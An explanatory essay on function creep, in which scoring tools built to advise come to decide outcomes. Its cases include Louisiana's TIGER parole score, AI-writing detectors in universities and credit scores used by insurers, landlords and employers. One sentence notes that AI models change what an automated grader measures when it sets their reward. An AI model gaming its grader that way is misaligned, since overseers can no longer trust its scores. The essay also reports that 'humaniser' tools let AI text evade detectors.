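# Function creep in AI evaluators and monitors: how oversight tools become decision makers

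## What function creep is, and when a score amounts to a decision

Function creep is a gradual, little-noticed change in what people use a system for, one that alters the system's role and that others may dispute. In Louisiana, researchers designed a risk score to match prisoners with classes and counselling, but since August 2024 the same score has determined which of them can apply for parole. The term function creep is familiar from the study of surveillance and technology law, where a typical case is a database that gains new uses. It applies equally to evaluators, which are tools that grade, score or classify a person, an action or a model, such as credit scores, medical risk scores and the automated graders that AI companies run on their own models. An evaluator that watches ongoing activity and raises flags is a monitor. Most of these tools start out informing someone else's decision.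 A tool becomes a gate when its output determines whether something goes ahead.

The Louisiana score is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state corrections department and Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica and Verite News that the aim was to "treat criminal thinking" by giving the prisoners at highest risk intensive therapy, addiction counselling and job training. Parole officials began to consult the score in 2018, and a 2024 law made a low rating a condition of parole. By Nordyke's account, then, the tool's actual use (what its operators do with its output) differed from its intended purpose (the use its maker states for it).

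### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", usually as a criticism, but in *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) found that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the proper activity of a data-processing system.

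A change must be "transformative" to count as function creep, so a fingerprint database that only doubles in size does not qualify. The changes to Eurodac, the European Union's asylum database, do. It originally held fingerprints, gender, a registration date and a country. According to EDRi's *Eurodac database repurposed to surveil migrants*, a 2016 recast of its founding regulation added names, nationalities, identity documents and new groups of people, and made it a "multi-purpose" instrument of migration policy.

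A change can happen "imperceptibly" without being secret, because each step looks like a modest extension of the one before and nobody asks whether the steps together have produced a different kind of system. In Koops's terms, the change looks linear but is not. The word "therewith" indicates that "contestable" follows from the other two terms. If a system has changed in kind without debate, people have good reason to debate the change now, though they may still conclude that it was a good one.

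Innovation also regularly changes what systems do, often more drastically. Koops argues that function creep differs because people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as one that calls for discussion. The definition therefore depends on how a change came about, whether or not it causes harm. It would exclude even a cruel reuse if a parliament had openly debated it.

Louisiana is hard to place on either side of that line. The legislature voted openly, but the bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, presented it as a way to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively", and efficiency measures tend to look linear. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had ratings above low (not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole). Taking such cases away from the parole board changed the board's purpose. One former member, Keith Jones, asked reporters why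 the state should have a parole board at all.

### Kornweitz's objection

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that it is a mistake to think of systems like face recognition as having a proper function from which later uses deviate. Such systems are "built to be repurposed", and the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. Calling each new use "creep" treats their normal operation as an accident and implies that designers had a control over use that they never had. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic made a similar point earlier in his book *Infoglut*, in a passage that Carrigan (2015) reproduces in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*. The techniques that find credit risks and disloyal phone customers are also used to look for terrorists, which makes repurposing "all but irresistible".

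Kornweitz argues that function creep is a departure from what somebody considers a system's correct purpose, and that those with power over the system get to define that purpose. In one of the essay's cases, the mere possibility of a new function put people at risk, without any change in processing. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data firm with ties to American intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would take them for informants. According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to personal data.

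Koops proposes regular review, as Kornweitz reports it, in which those responsible for a system look at how it functions and, where it has changed, argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do. That needs a baseline, and the Louisiana record shows how hard a baseline can be to establish. Nordyke described TIGER to reporters as a tool for rehabilitation. Yet LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an approving article from the university that helped build TIGER, describes a score that "guides critical decisions", including who should get parole, and compares it with an older questionnaire that the parole board had used. Nordyke had even helped one prisoner win release in 2016 with a TIGER score that somebody calculated specially for the hearing. The tool had always had some connection to parole, and the loud objections came once the score began to keep people in prison, as Kornweitz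 would expect.

TIGER, however, is a narrow instrument, fitted to 15 years of one state's prison releases, and is not especially flexible. The legislature could repurpose it because lawmakers had the authority to, which supports Kornweitz on power and undercuts the claim about technology. And if every system creeps all the time, the term no longer helps identify the changes worth arguing over. Turning the score from one factor among several into an absolute bar was a large change, whatever its original purpose. That is easier to see if we set stated purposes aside and look at where in a process a score takes effect.

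### From measurement to appeal

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a comparison of six state and county systems, states that "the function of an algorithmic system is an institutional outcome, not a technical property". Breaking the process into five links illustrates this.

First, someone records facts about a case, and then a model turns those facts into a score. *Triage Score* (2026) points out that in medicine and criminal justice the score usually estimates the chance of a bad outcome if nobody intervenes. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether detention, a test, or a home visit would help.

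The next step is to set a threshold, the score above or below which somebody acts. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) observes that any risk score becomes a classifier once someone picks a threshold. The resulting errors are false positives, harmless cases that the tool flags, and false negatives, harmful cases that it misses. How many of each to expect depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property. LSU put the share of people leaving Louisiana's prisons who return within five years at 42%. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend, but cannot identify which 40. A gate that turns away the whole group therefore also turns away the 60 people who would not reoffend.

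A score leads to an action only once someone adds a rule for acting on it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the algorithm gave staff a prediction of each child's risk but no advice on whether to take up, or "screen in", the case. To estimate what the algorithm would have achieved alone, the researchers had to add a rule themselves. They ranked the children by predicted risk and screened in from the top. People who read a score often supply such a rule without noticing. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who takes a high-risk score as a recommendation to test. In that paper's model, decision makers follow the score too much because they expect a penalty for going against it.

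The last link is appeal, the chance to have somebody correct the result. This is how the five links looked in Louisiana before and after the 2024 law, Act 11:

| Link | Before Act 11 | Under Act 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Offences, age at first arrest, work history, past parole revocations | The same |
| Score | A rating of low, moderate or high risk | The same |
| Threshold | None in law; board members weighed the rating as they saw fit | The rating must be low |
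| Action | Prisons chose programmes; the board took the rating as one factor | A moderate or high rating rules out parole |
| Appeal | The prisoner could dispute the rating before the board | No hearing at which to dispute it |

The top two rows describe the tool. LSU's researchers have kept adjusting the model over the years, but those adjustments did not cause the shift in power. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest ACT 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the law lists a low-risk designation alongside four other conditions, including a clean disciplinary record and completed coursework. It refers to any validated instrument that the corrections secretary approves, without naming TIGER.

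So a tool can gain power at any of the last three links without any change to its code. Officials can move the threshold. If lawmakers had barred only high-risk prisoners, those with a moderate rating would have kept their hearings. Officials can also attach a heavier action to the same threshold. Or they can narrow the appeal, which may matter most over time. Dedyaev notes that a frontline official can soften a rule for one person, but softening a rule inside a system requires redesigning the system, and an appeal procedure is the only built-in way to reverse its decisions.

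### Four routes

Scores come to settle outcomes by several routes, and real cases often combine them.

In one form of function creep, officials or firms take a score built for one purpose and use it for another. Employers and insurers consult credit data, for example, and Louisiana's parole officials adopted a score that prisons also used for choosing classes.

Another is automatic consequences, where the question stays the same but a flag that used to prompt an inquiry now triggers a penalty by itself. Michigan's MiDAS system handled the search for fraud in unemployment claims from start to finish, and it falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Dedyaev takes function creep to mean that a system does more things than before, and concludes that the concept misses cases where the official purpose stays the same but the balance shifts from support towards control. Dedyaev identifies this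 shift by whether the state or the claimant bears the burden of a false positive. Koops's wording seems broad enough to cover these cases, since a change of consequence can transform a system as thoroughly as a change of subject.

In other cases, a person still signs off and has the formal power to override the tool, meaning to decide against its recommendation, but almost never does. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the oversight often gave no meaningful control and could end up lending legitimacy to the output. Sometimes the reviewer is diligent but the problem arises at an earlier stage. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a 2021 paper by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, covers processes with several stages. Reviewing it for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt writes that perhaps its most significant point is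 that earlier automated steps shape the options available to whoever decides last. A recruiter who carefully reads every application on a shortlist has no say over the ones that software left off it.

In open delegation, the plainest of the four, an authority announces that the tool's output will settle the matter. Act 11 did this for refusals of parole. An open delegation is hardly "imperceptible", so on a strict reading of Koops it is not function creep by itself. It belongs here because it often follows a period of less visible reliance on the tool. By the time of Act 11, TIGER had been in parole files for six years, and some board members already refused anyone with a moderate or high rating.

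### A plain test

To test whether a score was advice or a decision in a particular case, we can ask whether the outcome would have been different with a different score and everything else in the file unchanged.

Suppose three towns use the same software to score public housing applicants from 0 to 100 on their risk of not paying rent, and Rosa scores 62 in each.

- In Ashby, a clerk sees the 62, rings Rosa's last landlord and offers her a flat. At 40 the clerk would have done the same.
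- In Barton, the software sends a refusal to everyone above 60. At 40 Rosa would have had an offer.
- In Colby, a clerk signs whatever the software proposes, and signs Rosa's refusal. At 40 the clerk would have signed an offer.

The score was advice in Ashby. It was a decision in Barton, and also in Colby despite the signature there.

The test should be applied across many files, because even a conscientious clerk may let the score break a tie. If a different score would have changed the result for four applicants in a hundred, the clerks are taking advice, but if it would have changed the result for 97, the score is the decision. A tool's influence is how much outcomes would change if its output were different or withheld. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) studies this influence in theory, specifically how far an algorithm's recommendations can steer people when a human always makes the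 final choice.

Whether a score amounts to a decision also depends on which outcome is at stake. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old serving 20 years on drug charges, had a parole hearing set for September 2024 and lost it because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. With a low rating he would have kept the hearing, but we can't know whether the board would have released him. The moderate score therefore decided that he would be refused parole, but a low score would not have decided that he would be released. Three years earlier, Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, came before a board whose member Alvin Roche' Jr. asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" The board voted unanimously to release him. Lawyers have the same difficulty in saying which step in a process counts as "the decision". In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*,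 Davis and Schwemer (2023) draw a chain from automated analysis to a score to a human's final choice, and write "Decision?" beside all three.

How often people agree with a score is a poor measure of its influence on them. A clerk who agrees with the software 95 times in 100 may be deferring to it, or may have read the same file and reached the same view, and telling these apart takes an experiment or something close to one. Totals can also mislead. By ProPublica's count, Louisiana's board freed 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, against 858 in the two years before. But the same law tightened the rules on discipline and voting, Landry appointed most of the board, and the pool of eligible prisoners had already been shrinking. A risk score did amount to a decision in at least 70 cases, where the state cancelled a hearing between August and mid-December 2024 because of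 the prisoner's score.

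## Why a score that works for one use can fail in another

Louisiana's Act 11 requires a low rating on a validated risk instrument. A specialist in educational or psychological testing would ask which use the instrument was validated for. The psychologist Samuel Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such". He argued that the meaning people give to a score and the actions they take because of it have to be valid. He considered it an empirical question whether either would hold for a different group or setting.

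*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rules of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" in their chapter on *Validity*. They give the example of a mathematics exam. A school might use the exam to place students in courses, which assumes that they will benefit from a certain kind of teaching; to award diplomas, which assumes that they have mastered a curriculum; or to inform college admissions, which assumes that they will cope with college work. Good evidence that the exam places students well does not show that it should decide who moves up a grade.

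Under Standard 1.4, anyone who uses a score for a purpose that nobody has validated must justify that use, with new evidence if necessary. According to the same chapter, higher stakes may call for stronger evidence. The state of Louisiana would therefore have had to justify its new use of TIGER, and studies of how well TIGER matches prisoners with classes would not have been enough.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument that leads from a score to a decision through a series of assumptions, any of which can fail. For instance, a school that uses a mathematics exam to select students for an advanced course has to assume that the course requires the skills tested, that poor writers don't lose marks for their writing, and that high scorers go on to do better in the course. People who repurpose a score usually keep the assumptions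 about what it measures and replace those about what to do with it. Even excellent evidence for the assumptions they keep can fail to support the new use.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that Messick and the Standards use "validity" to cover two questions, what scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. A biology exam may match the curriculum perfectly, but that isn't evidence that a school should withhold diplomas from students who fail it. Nor would the exam's keeping more teenagers in school be evidence that it measured biology. Cizek would keep "validity" for the question about meaning and use "justification" for the question about use. This seems clearer, because critics can then object to how a tool is used without denying that it measures something. For function creep, though, the disagreement is mostly about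 vocabulary, since both sides hold that an accurate score can be the wrong basis for a particular action.

### A threshold from the cost of errors

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how much certainty a use requires. Let p be the probability that a case really has the property the tool looks for. Acting on a case is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Leaving a case alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of leaving it is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, and rearranging that gives the threshold:

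p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a benefits office estimates the probability, p, that a claim is fraudulent. If a flag leads only to a phone call, bothering an honest claimant might do 1 unit of harm and missing a fraud 20, so the office should call whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a flag stops the claimant's income and brings a fine, penalizing an honest claimant might do 10 units of harm and letting a guilty one go 1, so p would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. (Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the units can differ between the two cases.) A 30% chance of fraud would therefore justify the call but not the fine.

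The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the action works. It also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 30 of every 100 cases scored at 30% have the property. Statisticians can check calibration, but setting the costs requires a judgement about whose losses count, and the officials who make that judgement are not the people who lose the income. An office that issues fines at the same threshold it used for phone calls is in effect treating a wrongful fine and an unnecessary call as equally costly.

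### Ten thousand cases

Many tools produce a bare flag with no probability attached, and people can easily overestimate how often a flag is right. Suppose the office runs 10,000 claims through such a tool, and 1% of the claimants, or 100 people, are guilty. The tool flags 90% of the guilty claimants, or 90 people, and 5% of the 9,900 innocent ones, or 495 people. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%.

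The maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since the tool classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

A 15% chance of guilt is well above the 5% that justifies a phone call and far below the 91% that justifies the fine. With the same costs as before, the errors add up as follows:

| Policy | Cost of errors if the action is a phone call | Cost of errors if the action is a fine |
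|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 2,000 | 100 |
| Act on the 585 flagged claims | 695 | 4,960 |
| Act on all 10,000 claims | 9,900 | 99,000 |

Using the flags as an audit list lets staff find 90 of the 100 frauds with 585 calls, and it reduces the damage from errors by about two thirds compared with having no tool. Issuing fines based on the same flags does about fifty times more damage than having no tool.

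To support the fine, the tool could produce at most 9 false flags alongside its 90 correct ones, which means wrongly flagging no more than one innocent claimant in 1,100 instead of the current one in 20. With its current error rates, the tool would also just reach the 91% mark if 36% of claimants were guilty. Moving a tool to a new population can therefore make its flags much more or much less trustworthy, even if its error rates stay the same.

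### Hidden errors and adaptation

This arithmetic depends on somebody finding out which flags were wrong. An office that phones the 585 flagged claimants can learn that 495 of them are innocent. If it fines them automatically instead, it will record 585 frauds unless claimants appeal. The office may still discover the 10 guilty people the tool missed some other way. Staff then mostly learn about cases where the tool was too lenient, which gives them a reason to lower the threshold.

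Errors are harder to detect when a tool refuses people than when it lets them through. A prisoner whom the board never releases can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble, and an applicant who is refused a loan can't show that she would have repaid it. The refusal can even cause the hardship that a credit score predicted. Outcomes are known only for the people the tool let through, so nobody can recheck its calibration on the rest. An institution can get some of this missing data by letting through a random sample of the cases it would otherwise refuse, though this is easier to defend for small loans than for violent offenders.

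Using a tool as a gate also gives people a reason to change whatever it measures, as AI models do in training when an automated grader sets their reward. AI-writing detectors, which estimate from style whether a language model produced a text, are one example. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten, sometimes lightly and sometimes from scratch. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the lightly edited versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. After all the rewrites went through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer.

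In that test, an author who had AI polish an abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then disguised it. The researchers did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, and the University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* warns that the university's own detector often picks up humanised text. But where disguise works, a growing share of those flagged will be people who didn't think they had anything to hide.

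### AI-writing detectors in universities

The best-known evidence against AI detectors is a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), which recounts the study, cautions that the result may not hold for current systems. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used a better method to count false positives, drawing on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. About half dated from before ChatGPT could have affected them, so any flag on those was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero, on its strictest setting, flagged 0.8% of these earlier applicants, and Pangram flagged 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants.

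Those figures hold only for particular products at particular settings. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that Pangram labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, its false positives rose to 6–12% of applicants, depending on the year. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on non-native academic writing from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, so a university that lets lecturers choose their own detector does not know its error rate.

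A flag can be strong evidence when the detector is good and the base rate is high. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants. Even if its false-positive rate was 1.4%, the highest of the three earlier years, at least 97% of those flags were correct, which is above the 91% that a severe sanction required in the example above. This assumes that the error rate has not risen since 2022, which is hard to check because no newer essays are guaranteed to be human-written. For the same reason, Isley and colleagues could not estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed.

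A flag that correctly identifies AI text can still be wrong about misconduct. The master's programme had banned all use of AI in applications, but many courses allow some help with language. The light edits that Karr and colleagues tested approximate that kind of help, though imperfectly, since the instructions asked the model to improve the prose generally, not just its grammar. The base rate also depends on what counts as an offence. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, found some AI use in 53.6% of recent Australian submissions but more than 80% AI text in only 10%, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). Both figures come from Turnitin's own system, so they can't serve as an independent check on it.

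Messick used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores caused by something the score isn't meant to measure, and vocabulary may be an example here. Karr and colleagues found higher scores for texts with more long and academic words. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry, though theologians may also use AI more. If errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 papers over a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of at least one. If errors instead depend on writing style, fewer students will ever be falsely flagged, but some will be flagged several times, and a second flag will be weaker confirmation of the first than it seems.

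Turnitin added its AI detector in 2023, with a warning that universities should not use a report as "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing that Australian Catholic University had nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including, immediately, any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. But emails and other documents that the ABC obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the report alone.

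One nursing student, Madeleine, waited six months for the university to clear her while her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate position. A paramedic student whose essay the detector rated 84% AI-written asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025) announced that staff would lose access to the AI reports after 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot. According to the internal documents, the university had by then known about problems with the tool for more than a year.

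The university treated an inquiry as a minor check, but for some students it was itself a penalty. An investigation that holds back a final-year transcript for six months harms an innocent student far more than a phone call does, so the threshold formula requires a correspondingly higher probability of guilt before the investigation begins.

Universities have since divided over whether to use AI detectors. The University of Waterloo discontinued Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and Washington State University did so in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to Washington State's instructors, estimated that a 1% error rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 assessments the university checked in autumn 2024. This is an upper figure for that rate because it assumes every paper was human-written. The University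 of Melbourne has kept its detector, and Fresno State, which is piloting one, tells staff to treat a report as "a starting point, not a conclusion". Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported that editors in publishing now also use detectors to weed out submissions.

Some Washington State faculty defended the tool in a post reproduced in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. They describe a flag as a useful checkpoint that prompts them to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing. They also complain that the memo justified the cancellation largely by citing uses that the university already prohibited. Their first argument holds as long as the comparison takes little effort, since even a flag with a 15% chance of being right is then a good reason to make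 it.

People still suspect AI writing after a detector is removed. Isley and colleagues studied an admissions office that used no detection software, and they estimate that applicants with AI-written essays still lost about 3.5 percentage points in their chance of admission. When five of the office's staff tried to pick out AI-written essays, they did better than chance but far worse than commercial detectors. Lecturers who rely on a hunch also make mistakes, and usually nobody has measured how often.

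For this defence to work, though, the inquiry has to find new evidence. In the benefits example, the odds that a flagged claimant is guilty are 90 to 495. To reach the 10 to 1 odds that justify the fine, an investigator needs further evidence that is 55 times as likely if the claimant is guilty as if they are innocent. When a student's paper is flagged as AI-generated, drafts, earlier work or a conversation about its content might provide further evidence, but rereading the flag cannot. The student union at Melbourne, UMSU, describes a hearing of about five minutes in which the panel asked the student only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation a week later. At Washington State, a third of the AI cases that reached the hearing board between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the accuser had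 brought no evidence besides the detector. The university's rule against relying on the detector alone prevented findings of guilt in those cases, but it did not stop instructors from bringing them.

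## Credit scores outside lending

American banks began to score borrowers during the Second World War, after many of their experienced credit officers had left for the war effort. The first scorecards were written instructions that let unskilled staff decide on loan applications. In 1956 Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded the company now called FICO and turned scoring into a statistical method. According to the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (2017), lenders were reluctant to let a formula make their decisions until the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Rona-Tas writes that the Federal Reserve's rules for that Act gave lenders protection from discrimination suits if they used a statistically sound score.

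In lending, the credit score came close to deciding applications from the start, because it replaced an expert's judgement. It later affected a wider range of decisions. Car insurers began to use credit histories in the late 1980s, and more than 90% of them now do. Employers began to use credit histories at about the time a 1988 law stopped them from giving applicants lie-detector tests. At first they reasoned that people in debt are more likely to steal, but they soon treated a credit record as evidence of general conscientiousness.

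In a 2009 survey of 433 firms, 60% checked the credit of at least some job candidates. In a different survey in 2018, the figure was 47%, according to Wu and Nelson (2022) in *Mission Creep*, a paper from the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns against these uses. They also cite a survey by TransUnion, which sells credit reports, in which about 90% of landlords ran credit checks on all prospective tenants.

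### What the law permits

Much of this reuse was always in the open. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the main federal law on credit records, refers to the needs of commerce for "consumer credit, personnel, insurance, and other information", as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2019) notes. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows lenders, employers, insurers, some government agencies, and anyone with a "legitimate business need" in a transaction the consumer has started to obtain a report. The last category is broad enough to include landlords. Consumers can also authorize a report in writing.

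On a strict reading of Koops, an employer's use of credit reports is therefore not function creep, because Congress openly approved it. But these provisions depend on the user's intended purpose and do not require evidence that the report predicts anything relevant to that purpose. The testing standards would require such evidence for each new use.

Congress set tighter limits on some uses. A child support agency that requests a report must certify that it will use the report for child support and not "for any other purpose". Employers instead have to tell the applicant about the check in a separate document, obtain written consent, and hand over a copy of the report before they act on it. Consent may not protect applicants much, because they could lose the job if they refuse. Landlords and insurers don't need consent, but they must notify people they turn down because of a report.

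It also matters whether the user sees a report or a score. A credit report is a record of a person's accounts, balances and late payments. A formula turns the report into a credit score, which estimates how likely the person is to fall 90 days behind on a debt. Employers generally receive the report rather than the score. A report has no threshold, so somebody has to interpret it. Wu and Nelson cite research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, who found that employers guess at the events behind an unpaid debt and test whether candidates can offer a sympathetic explanation.

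Insurers usually put a person's credit history through a separate formula designed to predict claims, so an insurance score is a new tool built from existing data. Landlords may get the credit report, an ordinary credit score, or a special tenant score. Experian has described 620 as the minimum credit score for renting an apartment, and a landlord who rejects everyone below it is screening tenants with a score designed for lenders.

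### Error propagation

Rona-Tas calls any use of credit ratings "off-label" unless it helps lenders judge whether someone will repay. The term comes from medicine, where it describes prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators have not approved it to treat. Off-label prescribing exposes new patients to a drug's side effects, and with antibiotics it can also change how well the drug works for its original purpose. Rona-Tas argues that off-label use of credit ratings has similar versions of both problems.

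The counterpart to side effects is error propagation. In simplified form, a lender's score is

score = w × (x + m) + e

where x is the person's true history, m is any mistake in the record, w is the weight that the formula gives to the record, and e is the formula's own prediction error. An insurer can replace w with a weight of its own, but if it buys the same record it also buys m. Lenders can put up with such mistakes because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out across thousands of loans. A borrower has only one record.

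Suppose 1,000 people each deal with a lender, an insurer, a landlord and an employer, and 5% of credit records contain a serious false entry. If all four firms use the same records, they each misjudge the same 50 people, making 200 wrong judgements in total. If each firm kept separate records with the same error rate and unrelated mistakes, about 200 wrong judgements would be spread over about 185 people, of whom about 171 would be misjudged only once. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so a firm that checks only its own error rate would not notice the difference.

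Real error rates are about this high. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 21% of consumers found mistakes that the credit bureaus then corrected. The corrections changed the scores of 13% of consumers, and for 5% the change was large enough to significantly affect future borrowing. The study relied on people to dispute their own records, so it did not cover mistakes in their favour.

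An advantage of shared records is that one correction fixes every later use. Credit bureaus usually have 30 days to investigate a dispute, but Rona-Tas writes that corrections can take years. A correction also does not bring back a job that has gone to someone else.

### Enhanced performativity

A rating is performative if it helps cause what it predicts. This already happens within lending, where a low score leads to a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and so lowers the next score. Off-label use, outside lending, adds more costs to this loop, and Rona-Tas calls the result enhanced performativity.

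In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben have the same income and expenses, and each has $100 left at the end of the month. A missed payment lowers a credit score by 40 points, and a year without trouble raises it by 20. Ben has missed one payment, so his score is 40 points below Ana's. Anyone with a score below 660 pays $40 a month more for credit. If insurers and landlords also use the score, insurers add $50 a month and landlords add $30.

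| | Ana | Ben, if only lenders use the score | Ben, if insurers and landlords use it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 680 | 640 | 640 |
| Extra monthly costs | $0 | $40 | $120 |
| Left over each month | $100 | $60 | −$20 |
| Score after a year | 700 | 660 | 600 |

If only lenders use the score, Ben is back at 660 after a year and the surcharge ends. If the others use it too, he runs short, misses another payment, and the gap between him and Ana grows from 40 points to 100. A later check would show that the original score predicted Ben's trouble correctly. Performativity can thus make a rating look more accurate while making people worse off. It can also hurt lenders, since Ben could have used the money he now pays his insurer to repay his loan.

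Rona-Tas concedes that the evidence for performativity is much weaker than the evidence for errors. The best evidence is an experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, in which borrowers randomly given higher interest rates and faster repayment schedules defaulted more often. That supports the loop within lending, but it does not show how much insurance premiums, rents or lost jobs add to it. Rona-Tas calls the wider loop "far from ironclad". Relatives can help with a bill, and an employer can overlook a bad record. People who know about the wider penalties may also be more likely to pay their debts on time.

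Errors can compound when the results of using credit data outside lending flow back into credit files. In 2007 Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, bought TALX, a payroll company with employment records from about 2,000 large employers. It later sold lenders a product called Decision 360 that combined credit histories with data on employment, income and wealth. If someone lost a job because of a false entry in their credit file, a lender using that product could count the same mistake twice, as a bad debt and as lost income.

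### Insurance claims

The case for using credit scores outside lending is strongest in car insurance. Wu and Nelson cite a 2003 industry-commissioned study in which drivers with the lowest credit-based insurance scores caused losses 33% above average and those with the highest scores caused losses 19% below average. The lowest scorers therefore cost insurers about 64% more than the highest. A 2016 study comparing the bottom and top tenths found a difference of about 65%. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission concluded that the scores predicted both the number and the cost of claims and acted only slightly as a proxy for race.

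Rona-Tas objects that many of these studies correlate the averages of large groups, which makes the scores look more informative about individuals than they are. Claims are also an imperfect measure of accidents, because a driver with savings may pay to repair a dented door to keep the premium down, while a poorer driver with the same dent has to claim.

This hardly matters to an insurer setting prices, because its costs come from claims. But it undermines the industry's explanation that people who manage money badly also drive badly, and it matters to anyone deciding whether a careful driver should pay more for being poor. In Cizek's terms, the scores can validly predict cost while their use in setting premiums still lacks justification.

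Prices don't follow risk closely either. A 2013 analysis by the Consumer Federation of America found that Allstate charged customers in the worst credit tier 39% more than those in the best, and State Farm charged 127% more. The studies of losses grouped drivers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a 65% difference in losses cannot easily explain both. Rona-Tas suggests that insurers also use high scores to find affluent customers who buy several policies and rarely shop around.

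As of 2022, California, Hawaii, Maryland and Massachusetts were among the few states that banned or sharply limited the use of credit scores in car or home insurance. Most states had laws based on an industry-supported model, which lets insurers use the scores but not as the sole reason to refuse a policy or raise a premium.

### Job performance

The evidence is much thinner for hiring. Wu and Nelson cite a study by the psychologists Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer that found no relationship between employees' credit reports and their performance ratings or dismissals for bad conduct, even at a financial services company. Speaking about whether credit reports are linked to job performance or fraud, a TransUnion official once said "we don't have any research to show any statistical correlation". A study of existing employees can miss a relationship if the employer has already turned away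 the applicants with the worst records. Still, the employers and bureaus that favour the checks have the most reason to produce better evidence, and they have had decades to do it.

A ban may not help the people it is meant to help, because employers who can no longer see credit reports may rely more on other information. They might ask for more experience, for example, which would shut out a different set of applicants.

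States have continued to limit employers' use of credit information. New York's law took effect on 18 April 2026 and, with a limited set of exemptions, covers credit reports, credit scores and some information that employers obtain directly from applicants (National Law Review, *New York State Extends Credit Check Restrictions Beyond New York City*, 2026). The state legislature will receive a report within two years that includes feedback from employers (Law and the Workplace, *New York State to Restrict Use of Consumer Credit Information in Hiring*, 2025). Fuchs's count of eleven states in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit* leaves out Delaware, where the law applies only to public employers. Elsewhere, the federal rules on notice and consent remain the main protection for applicants.

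### SafeRent

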